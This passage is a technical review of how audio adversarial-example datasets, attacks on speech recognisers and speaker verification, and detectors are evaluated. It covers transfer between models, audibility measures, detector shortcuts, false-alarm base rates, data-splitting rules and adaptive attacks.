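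Failed attacks can also make a detector look better than it is. In Olivier and Raj's targeted attack, the limit on the perturbation starts at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB and tightens only when Whisper outputs the target phrase, so a failed attack never has to become quieter. If the failed files are the noisiest in the set, they will be easy for a waveform detector to catch, and its score on the whole set will overstate how well it catches successful attacks.

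Filtering out failed attacks removes the recordings that were hardest to attack and makes the success rate impossible to calculate from the files. In the anomalous-pattern study, the attack on DeepSpeech succeeded on 92 of 100 Common Voice clips and 189 of 200 LibriSpeech clips. Someone given only the 281 successes couldn't tell whether the attacker had started with 300 clips or 3,000. The filter also tests files against one victim model under one set of conditions, so a file it removes might still fool another model.

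Keeping every attempt and labelling each file with its outcome is better, because users who want only successes can filter out the rest but cannot recover files the publisher deleted. The labels need to name the model and conditions, since an attack on RawNet may succeed as a file but fail once it is replayed and recorded.

Some releases come close to this. Zeng and colleagues say they published transcription details with their audio. A repository of attack code for DeepSpeech 0.1.1, mirrored on the code-hosting site OpenI, includes a few pairs of original and adversarial clips, each titled with the model's transcription. Anyone with that version of DeepSpeech can transcribe a clip and compare the result with its title. A large collection could allow the same check with a spreadsheet that lists each file's checksum, the model and decoder, and the outputs for the original and adversarial clips.

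## Comparing attacks on equal terms

An attack that succeeds on 95% of files isn't necessarily stronger than one that succeeds on 60%. It may have had easier recordings, shorter phrases, more computing time or permission to be louder. A fair comparison has to hold at least six things equal:

- The source clips. Olivier and Raj tried the Kenansville attack, which deletes the faintest frequencies in a recording, on clean audiobook speech. It did little at signal-to-noise ratios above 20 dB. They suspect it works better on poor recordings, like those its inventors published.
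- The target phrases and their length. As in dataset A, forcing a long phrase into a short clip takes a much louder perturbation.
- The victim model, including its version and decoder.
- What the attacker knows, from the model's parameters down to its final answer alone.
- The budget of computing time or queries.
- The limit on how audible the perturbation may be.

Testing an attack on only one recogniser design can give a misleading idea of its strength. Olivier and Raj attacked recognisers built on two common neural-network designs, LSTMs and Transformers. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every clip against the Transformers, with faint perturbations. Against the two LSTM models, its perturbations were louder and it succeeded on only 66% and 91% of clips. But the Transformers were harder than the LSTMs to attack with projected gradient descent.

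### Two datasets that don't rank two attacks

Samizade and colleagues report that adversarial examples are 99% similar to their originals with Carlini and Wagner's white-box method and 85% similar with the genetic search. This difference doesn't establish that the white-box attack is quieter, because the corpus, victim and task also differ. Carlini and Wagner's method was used on sentences against a full speech recogniser, and the genetic search on single words against a keyword spotter.

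The paper doesn't define similarity either. If 99% means that the perturbation has 1% of the recording's power, the signal-to-noise ratio is 20 dB. If it means 1% of the amplitude, the ratio is 40 dB. (Later in the paper, the same two percentages appear as the "difference" between normal and adversarial examples.)

The generation times allow a fairer comparison. Samizade and colleagues ran each method with its default settings on a machine with four Nvidia GTX TITAN graphics cards. For a one-second recording, the black-box attack took about 40 seconds on average, and the white-box attack took about four minutes with the same audio and target. However, the two methods seem to have attacked different models, and making a keyword spotter choose another label from a short list is easier than making DeepSpeech spell out a word.

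Zeng and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech with both white-box and black-box methods. The white-box attack was five times faster, even though the black-box attack, which used a different method from the Samizade paper's, had shorter targets. The 40 seconds in the Samizade paper are therefore probably due more to an easily attacked model than to a fast method.

### Equal steps, unequal effort

For AdvSV, Wang and colleagues ran projected gradient descent for 20 steps against every speaker-verification model "for a fair comparison". They say 20 steps were too few for RawNet, against which only 17% to 32% of the direct attacks worked after playback, depending on the equipment.

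If they are right, they compared an unfinished attack on RawNet with finished attacks on the others. Giving each model 20 steps is a fair way to measure how much damage an attacker can do in 20 steps, but not to find out which model is hardest to attack. For that, researchers should increase the number of steps for each model until the success rate stops rising, and publish the full curve of success rate against steps.

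The AdvSV ensemble attack had a larger step budget than the single-model attack. One round against its three surrogates can take 60 steps, and the attack may need several rounds. Its better transfer may come partly from this longer search.

A step also takes more computation in some methods than in others. Olivier and Raj allowed 100 steps for projected gradient descent, 2,000 for the genetic search and 5,000 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, at least as many as the original researchers used. This is a sensible way to measure how strong each attack can get, but it doesn't compare their efficiency. A genetic search submits a population of candidates in each round, so 2,000 rounds with 20 candidates each would need 40,000 queries.

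*Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports success rate, computing effort and audibility together. This is good practice because an attacker can usually improve one of the three by accepting a worse result on another.

### Why equal signal-to-noise ratios can sound different

A two-second clip might contain one second of speech, with a typical sample value of 3,000, followed by a one-second pause in which faint room noise has a typical value of 30. One perturbation might rise and fall with the recording, at about 95 during the speech and 1 in the pause, while another is a steady hiss of 67. Both give a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB.

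During the pause, the varying perturbation is 30 dB below the room noise, so nobody is likely to hear it. The steady hiss is 7 dB above the room noise, so a listener may well notice it as soon as the speaker stops.

The segmental signal-to-noise ratio shows the difference. It divides the clip into M short segments and averages their ratios:

SNRseg = (1/M) · Σ 10 · log₁₀(power of x in segment m / power of δ in segment m)

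The varying perturbation scores 30 dB in both halves, so its average is 30 dB. The hiss scores 33 dB during the speech and −7 dB in the pause, for an average of 13 dB.

Other measures have their own blind spots:

| Measure | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sample change (L∞ norm) | The biggest change to any one sample | Ignores how loud the recording is |
| Total size (L2 norm) | The square root of the perturbation's energy | Grows with the length of the clip |
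| Peak difference in decibels | Loudest sample of the perturbation against loudest of the recording | One click can determine the result |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Average power over the whole clip | Hides noise in the pauses |
| Segmental signal-to-noise ratio | Average of the ratios in short segments | Ignores frequency |
| PESQ | Sound quality, predicted with a model of hearing | Made for faults on telephone lines |
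| Learned quality scores, such as DNSMOS | Listeners' ratings, predicted by a neural network | Adversarial noise can mislead the network |

Published limits on how much an attack may change any one sample vary a lot. *WaveGuard* cites 100 for Carlini and Wagner's examples and 400 for two later attacks, and calls 500 fairly perceptible. But a limit of 100 means little unless we know how loud the speech is. If every sample changes by 100, the signal-to-noise ratio is 29.5 dB for speech with a typical sample value of 3,000 and 9.5 dB for speech at a tenth of that level.

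None of the numerical measures in the first five rows accounts for masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in frequency. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) used masking to shape attacks that were also meant to work when played in a room. Listeners found the shaped versions less distorted than the unshaped ones 91% of the time. They still judged the shaped versions different from the clean audio 71% of the time, compared with 95% for the unshaped ones.

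Measures designed to predict human ratings aren't a safe replacement. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) describes adversarial noise that shifts a learned quality score. An attacker who optimised against such a score could therefore get a good rating without making the audio sound better. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) uses PESQ and the signal-to-noise ratio but says that nobody knows how closely they match human hearing.

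*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) prepared 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips for listeners to rate, and concluded that existing similarity measures did not match the ratings well enough. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023) tested six measures against human ratings of altered speech. Earlier studies had used one measure for attacks hidden in music and another for attacks that distort speech. Until one measure works for both kinds of attack, readers can't use scores from a paper on each to tell which attack is easier to hear.

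### Do attacks transfer between recognisers?

In *SoK*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) gave the attacker nearly ideal conditions for a transfer attack. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values. They then took 98 clips that every copy transcribed correctly and altered them using Carlini and Wagner's method, with 11 target transcriptions such as "open the door".

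None of the 17,243 attack files produced its target phrase on another copy of the model. The phrases didn't even appear among the ten most likely transcripts. The files also failed on copies trained with the same seed, which Abdullah and colleagues attribute to small random differences in how graphics cards run the training.

The researchers saved several versions from the same search, so the 17,243 files are not independent tests. There were at most 1,078 pairs of clip and phrase. Zero successes in 1,078 would still be strong evidence that these attacks don't transfer between these models.

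Projected gradient descent transferred no better, although Abdullah and colleagues had expected its high-confidence files to transfer more easily. Their total of 239,968 files leaves out the 64,293 aimed at "open the door", so about 304,000 files seem to have failed.

Transfer did occur when the target was close to what the speaker had said. For "Mary had a little lamb", such a target might be "Mary belittled a lamb". When the target was the model's second most likely transcript, 6.5% of the files with quieter perturbations and 40% of those with louder ones transferred. With the third most likely transcript, the rates were 3% and 31%. Transfer rates are therefore hard to compare unless the targets are equally far from the original words and the perturbations equally loud.

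*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) also reports limited transfer, here between DeepSpeech and a Transformer. Olivier and Raj found the first exception in their comparison of recognisers, where targeted attacks partly transferred between versions of Wav2Vec2, a model that learns from unlabelled audio before it learns to transcribe (self-supervised pretraining).

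Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, then tested this directly, with one of the researchers behind the 2020 result on the team. They computed 85 attacks on two pretrained models together, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, and used a third, Data2Vec, to choose the best version of each. The average signal-to-noise ratio was 30 dB. They tried the same files on 12 other models:

| Victims not used to make the files | Number of models | Targeted success |
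|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on similar audiobook speech | 6 | 50% to 81% |
| Pretrained on other or more varied speech | 2 | 20% and 22% |
| No self-supervised pretraining | 4 | 6% to 8% |

These success rates are calculated in an unusual way, as 100% minus the word error rate against the target, so a file transcribed with eight of the ten target words correct scores 80%. Abdullah and colleagues counted only exact matches in 2020, which would make the same file a failure. The 6% to 8% may be just coincidence, since unrelated English sentences often share a word such as "the".

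Even so, a score of 81% is far above chance, so the 2020 finding doesn't apply to all recognisers. Pretraining seems to be the main reason. In a further test, attacks hardly transferred in either direction between pretrained models and models of the same design trained from scratch. Fewer than 12% of characters matched the target, compared with about 15% to 20% for two random sentences.

The 85 files are in Olivier's LibriSpeech set, and the paper confirms that the 0.015 in their label is the limit on each sample. Anyone can run the same files on a newer recogniser and add a row to the table.

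### Speech Robust Bench

To compare victim models instead of attacks, researchers normally have to make new attack files for each model. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025) did this as part of a broader test of speech recognisers. Its 114 scenarios include background noise, echo, accents, dinner-party conversations, changes of speed and adversarial attacks. The main score is the rise in word error rate compared with clean speech. For ordinary disturbances, the researchers also adjust the score for how badly each one damages the sound.

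The two adversarial tests are both untargeted and white-box. One uses projected gradient descent to compute a separate perturbation for every recording. The other uses a set of recordings to compute one universal perturbation for each model, then adds it to recordings outside that set. Both tests use signal-to-noise ratios of 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB. Shah and colleagues published most of their altered audio but no attack files, because the attacks "must be computed separately for each target ASR model".

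The table shows five of the more than 20 English models they tested. The scores are increases in word error rate, in percentage points, except in the column for ordinary disturbances, which uses the adjusted score. Lower is better throughout.

| Model | Ordinary disturbances | Separate attacks, LibriSpeech | Separate attacks, TED talks | Universal attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 13.0 | 43.6 | 63.6 | 6.2 |
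| Canary 1B | 17.5 | 61.7 | Not given | 14.8 |
| HuBERT XL | 33.5 | 54.4 | 19.1 | 13.9 |
| Whisper base | 33.6 | 96.7 | 80.3 | 2.7 |
| Wav2Vec2 large | 42.4 | 44.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that Wav2Vec2 models are the most robust to separate attacks, although they cope poorly with ordinary disturbances. The ranking under attack depends on the corpus. Averaged over LibriSpeech and the TED talks, Wav2Vec2 large scores 31.1 and Whisper large 53.6 (lower is better), but Whisper large is slightly ahead on LibriSpeech alone, so Wav2Vec2 large's whole advantage comes from the TED talks. Canary's average covers only LibriSpeech, so ranking it against the two-corpus averages is unfair to Canary.

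The choice of attack matters as much. Whisper base scores worst in the table under separate attacks and best under the universal one. Larger models generally did better across the benchmark, but the universal attack hurt Whisper large more than Whisper base.

The averages also combine 40 dB perturbations, which few people would notice, with 10 dB ones that anyone would hear. A model could do well on the faint attacks and still get a poor average. The description of the attacks gives the noise levels but not the number of steps, so, as with RawNet, a model that takes more steps to attack could look more robust than it is.

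### Which comparisons can use stored files

Stored files work well for comparing how attacks transfer, because every new victim model receives exactly the same audio. For a fair comparison, the attacks need the same source clips, targets, surrogate models and noise limit, and the collection has to include files that failed. AdvSV comes close to meeting these conditions because it applies two attacks to the same clips and models, but it runs them for different numbers of steps.

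Audibility is also a property of the file, so researchers can compare it without the victim model or the attack code. *Beyond Lp clipping* (2021) provides a useful design, in which listeners heard pairs of clips and said which was noisier. In six pairs, two attacks produced the same transcription, so only the technique differed. In the other four, the clips were identical, which shows how often people report a difference that isn't there. *Dompteur* also kept the target text the same when listeners ranked attacks by quality.

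The audio doesn't record how long an attack's search took or how many queries it made. A publisher can list these figures, but comparing two attacks still means running both on the same hardware against the same victim. Papers often omit even basic test conditions. When Abdullah and colleagues compiled their tables of published attacks, they emailed the researchers about the gaps and needed a separate symbol for attacks that nobody had tested but that their inventors believed would work.

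Researchers also have to rerun an attack to measure its strength on a new model. In the 2020 experiments, files made to attack one copy of DeepSpeech failed on all the other copies, but new attacks computed on those copies succeeded.

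## Comparing detectors on shared data

Research groups can run their detectors on the same files, which should make detectors easier to compare than attacks. But the adversarial recordings in a collection may differ from the bona fide ones in ways other than the perturbation, and a detector can score well by learning one of those differences.

### Shortcuts

Researchers call a misleading cue of this kind a shortcut. A well-known example is in the 2019 edition of ASVspoof, where genuine recordings had longer silences at both ends than fake ones. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) tested a model that used only the length of the silence. Such a model does well above chance, according to *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026). *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019) found that many detectors of replayed speech also relied on silence,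 and concluded that the reported scores overstated the detectors' performance.

A detector can also do worse on new recordings because they are harder. Telephone compression, for example, hurts almost any detector. To distinguish this from reliance on a shortcut, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, changed only the suspected cue, adding four seconds of silence or noise to the start or end of each clip, and measured the effect. For one detector, every version of this test multiplied the detection cost, a weighted combination of misses and false alarms, by at least 44.

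Part of that result may arise because the detector takes in about four seconds of audio, so padding at the start could push out nearly all the speech. Padding at the end is better evidence of a shortcut, because it leaves the speech where it was.

More training data doesn't necessarily stop detectors from relying on silence to spot fake speech. The organisers of ASVspoof 5 trimmed the silence in the evaluation set, but Rubio and colleagues found that silence still differs between real and fake speech in the training set. Adding that set to the 2019 data made detectors rely on silence more.

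### Training on one attack and testing on another

Samizade and colleagues trained a small neural network on their two datasets, using a standard summary of each clip's spectrum as input. They used 75% of the files for training and 25% for testing, and averaged the results of ten runs. Half the files are adversarial, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on dataset A (white-box) | Tested on dataset B (black-box) |
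|---|---|---|
| A | 99.31% | 82.07% |
| B | 48.76% | 98.42% |
| A and B | 95.53% | 96.41% |

The network trained on B did no better than chance on A. The perturbations in B are much louder, so a network trained on them may miss the fainter ones in A. But the two datasets also differ in corpus and clip length, so the drop could come from any of these differences. Running both attacks on the same clips against the same model would isolate the effect of the attack.

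The high scores on the diagonal may also overstate how well the network detects attacks, because the normal clips are not the originals of the attacked ones. Any difference in how the researchers chose or processed the two groups could help the network tell them apart. For example, every adversarial file came from an attack program, while the normal files may have come straight from the corpus. If the program slightly changed the volume or the rounding, the network could score 99% by learning to recognise those changes instead of the attack itself.

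Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but the design can't rule it out. The network scored 100% on short phrases hidden in long clips, which have the faintest perturbations in dataset A, so it wasn't just measuring loudness. It may have learned a real pattern in the perturbations or some trace of the processing. A simple test would be to pass the original clips through the attack program with the perturbation set to zero and check whether the network flags them.

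Samizade and colleagues also trained the network on attacks with two of the three target phrases and tested it on the third. It scored between 99.26% and 99.82%, about the same as on phrases it had trained on. But every source clip in dataset A was attacked with all three phrases, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers kept the training and test sets from sharing source clips, as they did in the main experiment. If they didn't, the network had already trained on other versions of every attacked recording in the test.

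### What the AdvSV detector had learned

For AdvSV, Wang and colleagues built a one-class detector, which learns what genuine speech looks like, without training on attacks, and flags anything too different. It rebuilds each clip with a vocoder, a program that generates speech from a compact description, then subtracts the result from the original and analyses the difference.

They tested it under several conditions. The table gives the equal error rates.

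| Bona fide clips used for training | Clips to detect | Single-model attack | Ensemble attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not replayed | Replayed attacks | 3.49% | 3.20% |
| Replayed | Replayed attacks | 33.53% | 34.61% |
| Not replayed | Attacks as files | 66.73% | 69.83% |

The detector achieved its error rate of about 3% mostly by recognising that a clip had been played through a loudspeaker. When Wang and colleagues replayed clips with no perturbation, the detector still told them apart from ordinary speech with an error rate of 6.66%. Adding a perturbation lowered the error rate by only about three percentage points.

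On attack files that nobody had replayed, it did worse than guessing. Reversing all its answers would have lowered the 66.73% to 33.27%.

The middle row is harder to interpret. The paper describes the test set as the same one used for the first row, but it also says that both the training and the test data went through playback. If the bona fide test clips were not played back, they would have been the ones that differed from the detector's replayed training speech, and the 33.53% would be weak evidence about the effect of perturbations.

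The results for individual devices suggest that the detector was still responding to the equipment. For single-model attacks, the error rate in this condition ranged from 2.27% with the $90 loudspeaker and the more expensive Android phone to 65.13% with the $50 loudspeaker and the iOS phone. The attack files were the same each time, so the error rate should not vary so much if the detector were responding to the perturbations.

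A replay detector can still be useful. Genuine customers usually speak straight into the phone, so signs of a loudspeaker are good reason for suspicion. But these scores aren't evidence of progress in detecting perturbations, which Wang and colleagues conclude is the harder task.

### Could the same shortcut remain in AdvSV 2.0?

Wang and colleagues used AdvSV 2.0 to compare an earlier detector with a new one, CODA-OCC. The earlier detector passes each clip through a vocoder, which tends to remove a perturbation, and flags the clip if its speaker-verification score changes a lot. CODA-OCC is another one-class detector, whose training brings the representations of audiobook and interview speech closer together so that it treats both as normal.

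The new detector lowered the equal error rate from 19.8% to 11.2%. With thresholds set on separate validation data, missed attacks fell from 30.0% to 11.2%, while false alarms barely changed, from 12.1% to 11.3%. On VoxCeleb2 interviews, the new detector raised more false alarms than the old one, 19.9% against 17.3%. On Libri-Light audiobooks, its false alarm rate was 2.6%.

The table of data splits lists bona fide clips from Libri-Light and VoxCeleb2, but no replayed ones. Most of the attacks were played through a loudspeaker, so the shortcut from the first collection may still be there.

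A detector that flagged every replayed clip and nothing else would raise no false alarms on the bona fide clips and would miss only the attacks that nobody had replayed. AdvSV 2.0 has 45,352 of those. Even if all of them are among the 547,264 attacks in the test set, the detector would miss 8.3% of the attacks, which is better than CODA-OCC's 11.2%. A detector could therefore match the published result without learning anything about perturbations. This doesn't prove that CODA-OCC works this way, but it may be detecting loudspeakers while the earlier method it is compared with detects perturbations.

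Clip length is another possible shortcut. The attacks in the test set average 4.6 seconds (hours of audio divided by number of clips), compared with 7.7 seconds for the VoxCeleb2 clips and 19.0 seconds for the Libri-Light clips. If the detector processes whole clips, length alone could separate many of the attacks from the bona fide speech.

Both possibilities are easy to check. The researchers had already replayed 10,300 clean recordings from VCTK, a corpus of read English, to train their replay simulator. They could test CODA-OCC on similar replayed clean speech, report the miss rate separately for replayed and unreplayed attacks, and cut every clip to the same length.

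### Detectors that use the recogniser's output

Zeng and colleagues reported the highest accuracy on any of these collections, 99.88%. Their detector relies on the fact that most attacks fool only the recogniser they target:

1. Transcribe the clip with the recogniser that needs protection and with several others.
2. Convert the transcripts into phonetic codes, so that words that sound alike count as similar.
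3. Score how similar the protected recogniser's transcript is to each of the others, from 0 to 1.
4. Pass the scores to a classifier, which decides whether the clip is adversarial.

The best version protected DeepSpeech 0.1.0 by comparing it with DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and with Google's and Amazon's recognisers. It had a false-alarm rate of 0.04% and a miss rate of 0.21%, or about one false alarm and five misses in 4,800 files. It also detected unfamiliar attacks much better than Samizade and colleagues' network did. Versions with more than one comparison recogniser caught at least 99% of black-box attacks after training only on white-box ones, and vice versa. However, the comparison recogniser has to be accurate. With Kaldi, the detector's accuracy was below 80% because Kaldi made too many mistakes on ordinary speech.

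The lack of bona fide Common Voice recordings in the collection also makes this detector look better than it is. Recognisers' transcripts of such recordings would differ more often even without an attack, so the false-alarm rate on them could be well above 0.04%.

Pizarro, Kolossa and Fisher (2023), in *DistriBlock*, needed only one recogniser. At each step, a recogniser gives every possible output token (a character or part of a word) a probability, and they expected an attack to make these probabilities less decisive. One of their measures is entropy:

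H = −Σ p · log p

The entropy is 0.06 if one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01, and 0.69 if both have 0.5. The detector averages a measure like this over the clip and flags the clip if the average is unusual for bona fide speech.

One study made its own attacks, using LibriSpeech, Common Voice and a Mandarin corpus. Each test used 100 bona fide clips and attacked versions of the same clips, so the detector couldn't rely on differences in speaker, microphone or corpus. The study also tested bona fide clips with background noise, to check that the detector wasn't simply flagging bad recordings.

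Pizarro and colleagues measured the results with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen bona fide clip. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For targeted attacks made with Carlini and Wagner's method, the average AUROC was 0.99 against clean speech and 0.97 against noisy speech. For untargeted attacks made with the genetic search, the simple detector's AUROC was only 0.60. When they chose thresholds meant to catch at least half of the untargeted attacks, the simple detector flagged 49% of clean clips on average.

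*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, from 2026, describes a detector that runs the same recogniser in three number formats, one 32-bit and two 16-bit, and compares the transcripts. Ordinary speech usually gives the same text each time, but the text from adversarial audio is more likely to change. For one recogniser, switching from the 32-bit format to one of the 16-bit formats stopped 83 of 100 attacks from producing the exact target phrase. A dataset entry should therefore record the number format as well as the model version.

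The study compared four detectors on the same new files, with 200 attacks on each of 12 trained recognisers. PVP's AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.98, and DistriBlock did better on ten of the 12 recognisers. However, PVP needs only transcripts, while DistriBlock needs the token probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide. A third detector, which compares the transcript of part of a clip with that of the whole, didn't work on clips of one or two words. The researchers excluded those clips, so its scores come from a slightly different test.

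Neither study used the older collections. Both methods run the recogniser being attacked, so they need attacks computed on that recogniser. But the researchers published only selections of their own audio. The *Precision Varying Prediction* demonstration page has three LibriSpeech clips, each with two attacked versions. Other groups can use the code to make similar files, but they can't test a new detector on the full original set.

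| Detector | Attack files | Bona fide test clips | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samizade and colleagues | Own, all public | Not the originals of the attacked clips | 98% to 99% accuracy on the attack used in training |
| Zeng and colleagues | 990 from Carlini and Wagner, the rest their own; all public | LibriSpeech only | 99.88% accuracy |
| CODA-OCC | AdvSV 2.0, their own collection | None listed as replayed | 11.2% equal error rate |
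| DistriBlock | Own, selection public | The originals, clean and noisy | Average AUROC of 0.99 on targeted attacks |
| PVP | Own, selection public | LibriSpeech | AUROC of 0.75 to 0.98 |

The results in the last column don't rank the detectors, because the files, the victims and even the measures differ.

### How many alarms would be real?

Test sets usually contain far more attacks than a real service would receive. If attacks make up a share p of all clips, and the detector catches a share d of the attacks and wrongly flags a share f of the bona fide clips, then the share of alarms that are real is

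p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f)

Suppose a bank uses a detector that, like CODA-OCC, misses 11.2% of attacks and wrongly flags 11.2% of harmless clips, and one clip in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million clips, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches about 89 of them. It also raises about 112,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,260 is real. In a test set that was half attacks, 89% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

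The equal error rate doesn't show how many more attacks the bank would miss if it changed the threshold to reduce false alarms. The miss rate at a fixed, very low false-alarm rate would be more useful to the bank.

Even with Zeng and colleagues' detector, which has a false-alarm rate of 0.04% and misses 0.21% of attacks, only about 20% of alarms would be real at this attack rate. That false-alarm rate is based on a single false alarm in 2,400 clips, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.001% to 0.23%. The share of real alarms could therefore be as low as 4% or as high as 90%.

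For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is below that, a test would need about 30,000 bona fide clips with no false alarms. The AdvSV 2.0 test set is large enough, with 123,817 bona fide clips. A test with 100 bona fide clips, like the ones for DistriBlock, can't distinguish a rate of 0.01% from one of 1%.

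### Rules for splitting a collection

Many of these problems arise when researchers decide which files to use for training and which for testing. Four rules would prevent the most common ones:

- **Speaker.** No voice should appear in both parts, or the detector may learn to associate certain people with attacks. AdvSV 2.0 follows this rule.
- **Source recording.** The original, all its attacked versions and all its replays belong in the same part. In AdvSV 2.0, that means keeping at least 80 files together for each impostor clip.
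- **Attack.** At least one attack method should appear only in the test set, since real attackers won't limit themselves to familiar methods. It should use the same source clips or corpus as the others, so that a drop in accuracy has only one likely cause. AdvSV 2.0 can't provide a strong test of this kind, because all its attacks are forms of projected gradient descent.
- **Device.** At least one loudspeaker and one phone should appear only in the test set.

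The device rule leaves much less data for training and testing. AdvSV has nine combinations of three loudspeakers and three phones. Reserving one loudspeaker and one phone for testing leaves four combinations for training and only one in which both devices are new. The other four pair a device used in training with a new one, and researchers should report those results separately.

The margin of error should also be based on the number of source recordings, not the number of files. In Samizade and colleagues' dataset A, a quarter of the attacks amounts to 225 files, but they come from only 75 recordings.

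No split into training and test data can correct a difference between attacks and bona fide clips that runs through the whole collection. For example, if only the attacks were played through a loudspeaker, reserving one loudspeaker for testing doesn't help, because the detector can still learn what loudspeakers have in common. Publishers have to put bona fide clips through the same playback, file conversion and trimming as the attacks, and researchers need those clips in both the training and the test data.

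## Why stored examples cannot prove a defence robust

A defence that stops every file in a collection may still fail against someone who knows how it works. Researchers call an attack designed with that knowledge an adaptive attack. The argument against relying on stored files has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A defence is robust only if it resists the best attack anyone can make within agreed limits.
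2. Attackers computed the stored files before the defence existed, so they made no attempt to get round it.
3. Therefore, stopping the files shows only that the defence stops those files.

### How well the argument holds

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses the usual definition of robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can check every perturbation for a realistic model, so researchers run attacks instead, and an attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. If a classifier still labels 60% of inputs correctly under one attack, its robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack may lower that limit.

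A stronger attack can greatly lower a defence's measured accuracy. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues retested an image defence that combines several models and had a reported accuracy of 48% under attack. Tripling the attack's step size lowered this to 26%. Running 250 steps instead of 10 lowered it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times on each image lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack, repeated a few times on the remaining images, reduced it to zero, whereas examples saved from the original attack would still give 48%.

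Most of a company's attackers may use public tools and know nothing about its defence. Stopping them is worthwhile, but the company should then claim only that its defence stops known attacks.

The second premise has exceptions. Someone could publish files computed against a defended model, and those would seriously test that defence, but not later ones. More often, researchers develop a detector using the same collection on which they report its score, which makes the problem worse than the premise suggests. The defender has then seen the attacks, which were made without knowledge of the defence.

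Catching several unfamiliar kinds of attack, as Zeng and colleagues' detector did, is some reason to expect a detector to catch others. But an attacker looks for the kinds it misses, and usually finds them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how researchers evaded ten detection methods in one early study and broke seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference in another. Tramèr and colleagues then got past all thirteen defences they tried, although the inventors of nearly all of them had already attempted adaptive attacks. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, and they don't claim that the ideas are worthless.

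Stored files are still useful for ruling out defences. If a file works on the unprotected model and still works with the defence switched on, the defence has failed on that file. Transcribing 900 short clips is also quick, whereas recomputing 900 white-box attacks would take about 11 days at the 18 minutes per file that Zeng and colleagues needed. Rerunning the same files can also show whether a software update has broken a defence that used to work, and two laboratories can repeat the test exactly.

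### Temporal dependency detection

*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* proposed a detector that needs only one recogniser and no training. It transcribes the first half of a recording and then the whole recording, and compares the first transcript with the matching part of the second. In ordinary speech the two usually agree. For a clip transcribed in full as "then good bye said the rats and they went home", the first half gave "then good bye said the raps". For an attacked clip transcribed in full as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", the first half gave "he goes cancer".

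The detector caught all 25 CommanderSong files. Its AUROC on Carlini and Wagner's attack was 0.936 for Common Voice clips and 0.930 for LibriSpeech. A small neural network trained for the same task scored 0.712 and 0.645.

The researchers also tried adaptive attacks of their own. Two of the three designs almost never worked. The third prepared the perturbation for particular portions of the recording, and the result depended on which portion the detector checked:

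| Portions the attack prepared for | Portion the detector checked | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One half | One half | 0.607 |
| One half | Two thirds | 0.957 |
| One half | Random, 20% to 80% | 0.889 |
| One half, two thirds and three quarters | One half | 0.665 |
| One half, two thirds and three quarters | Random, 20% to 80% | 0.785 |

They concluded that checking a random portion appeared robust in all cases. That was optimistic even by their own figures, since an AUROC of 0.785 means the detector rates a genuine clip as more suspicious than an attacked one in about a fifth of comparisons. Still, *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) described the detector as simple and highly effective against traditional attacks.

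Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the adaptive attacks did not always succeed, even though they had no limit on loudness and could simply have drowned out the speech. If an unlimited attack fails, the attack itself must be at fault, so the team wrote its own version and tested it on the random-portion detector. The new attack fooled both the recogniser and the detector every time.

The attacker also needed only slightly larger changes to evade the detector. The largest change to any sample had a median of 46 steps in a 16-bit file, compared with 41 without the detector, a difference of 1 dB. For speech with a typical sample value of 3,000, changing every sample by 46 would give a signal-to-noise ratio of 36 dB, and few listeners would notice the noise.

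The AUROC of 0.93 was correct, and anyone who reruns the detector on the 2018 files should get much the same figure because the files haven't changed. The detector is still used as a baseline, for example in the 2026 comparison with PVP, but neither its score there nor the 0.93 measures how well it works against an attacker who prepares for it.

The 2018 paper rejected another defence, which halves the sampling rate and then restores it, because adaptive attacks beat it on 92% of LibriSpeech clips and 90% of Common Voice clips. But those attacks had to be about 15 dB louder at their peak than ordinary ones. The rejected defence forced attackers to add more loudness than the recommended one did, although different teams ran the two tests and a more skilled attacker might well reduce the 15 dB. The extra loudness an adaptive attack needs is therefore worth reporting alongside its success rate.

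### How RobustBench tests image classifiers

RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers designed to resist attack. Unlike the audio collections, which provide stored attacks, it provides the models and computes new attacks on each one. By 2021, Croce and colleagues had compiled more than 120 evaluations and offered over 80 of the models for download.

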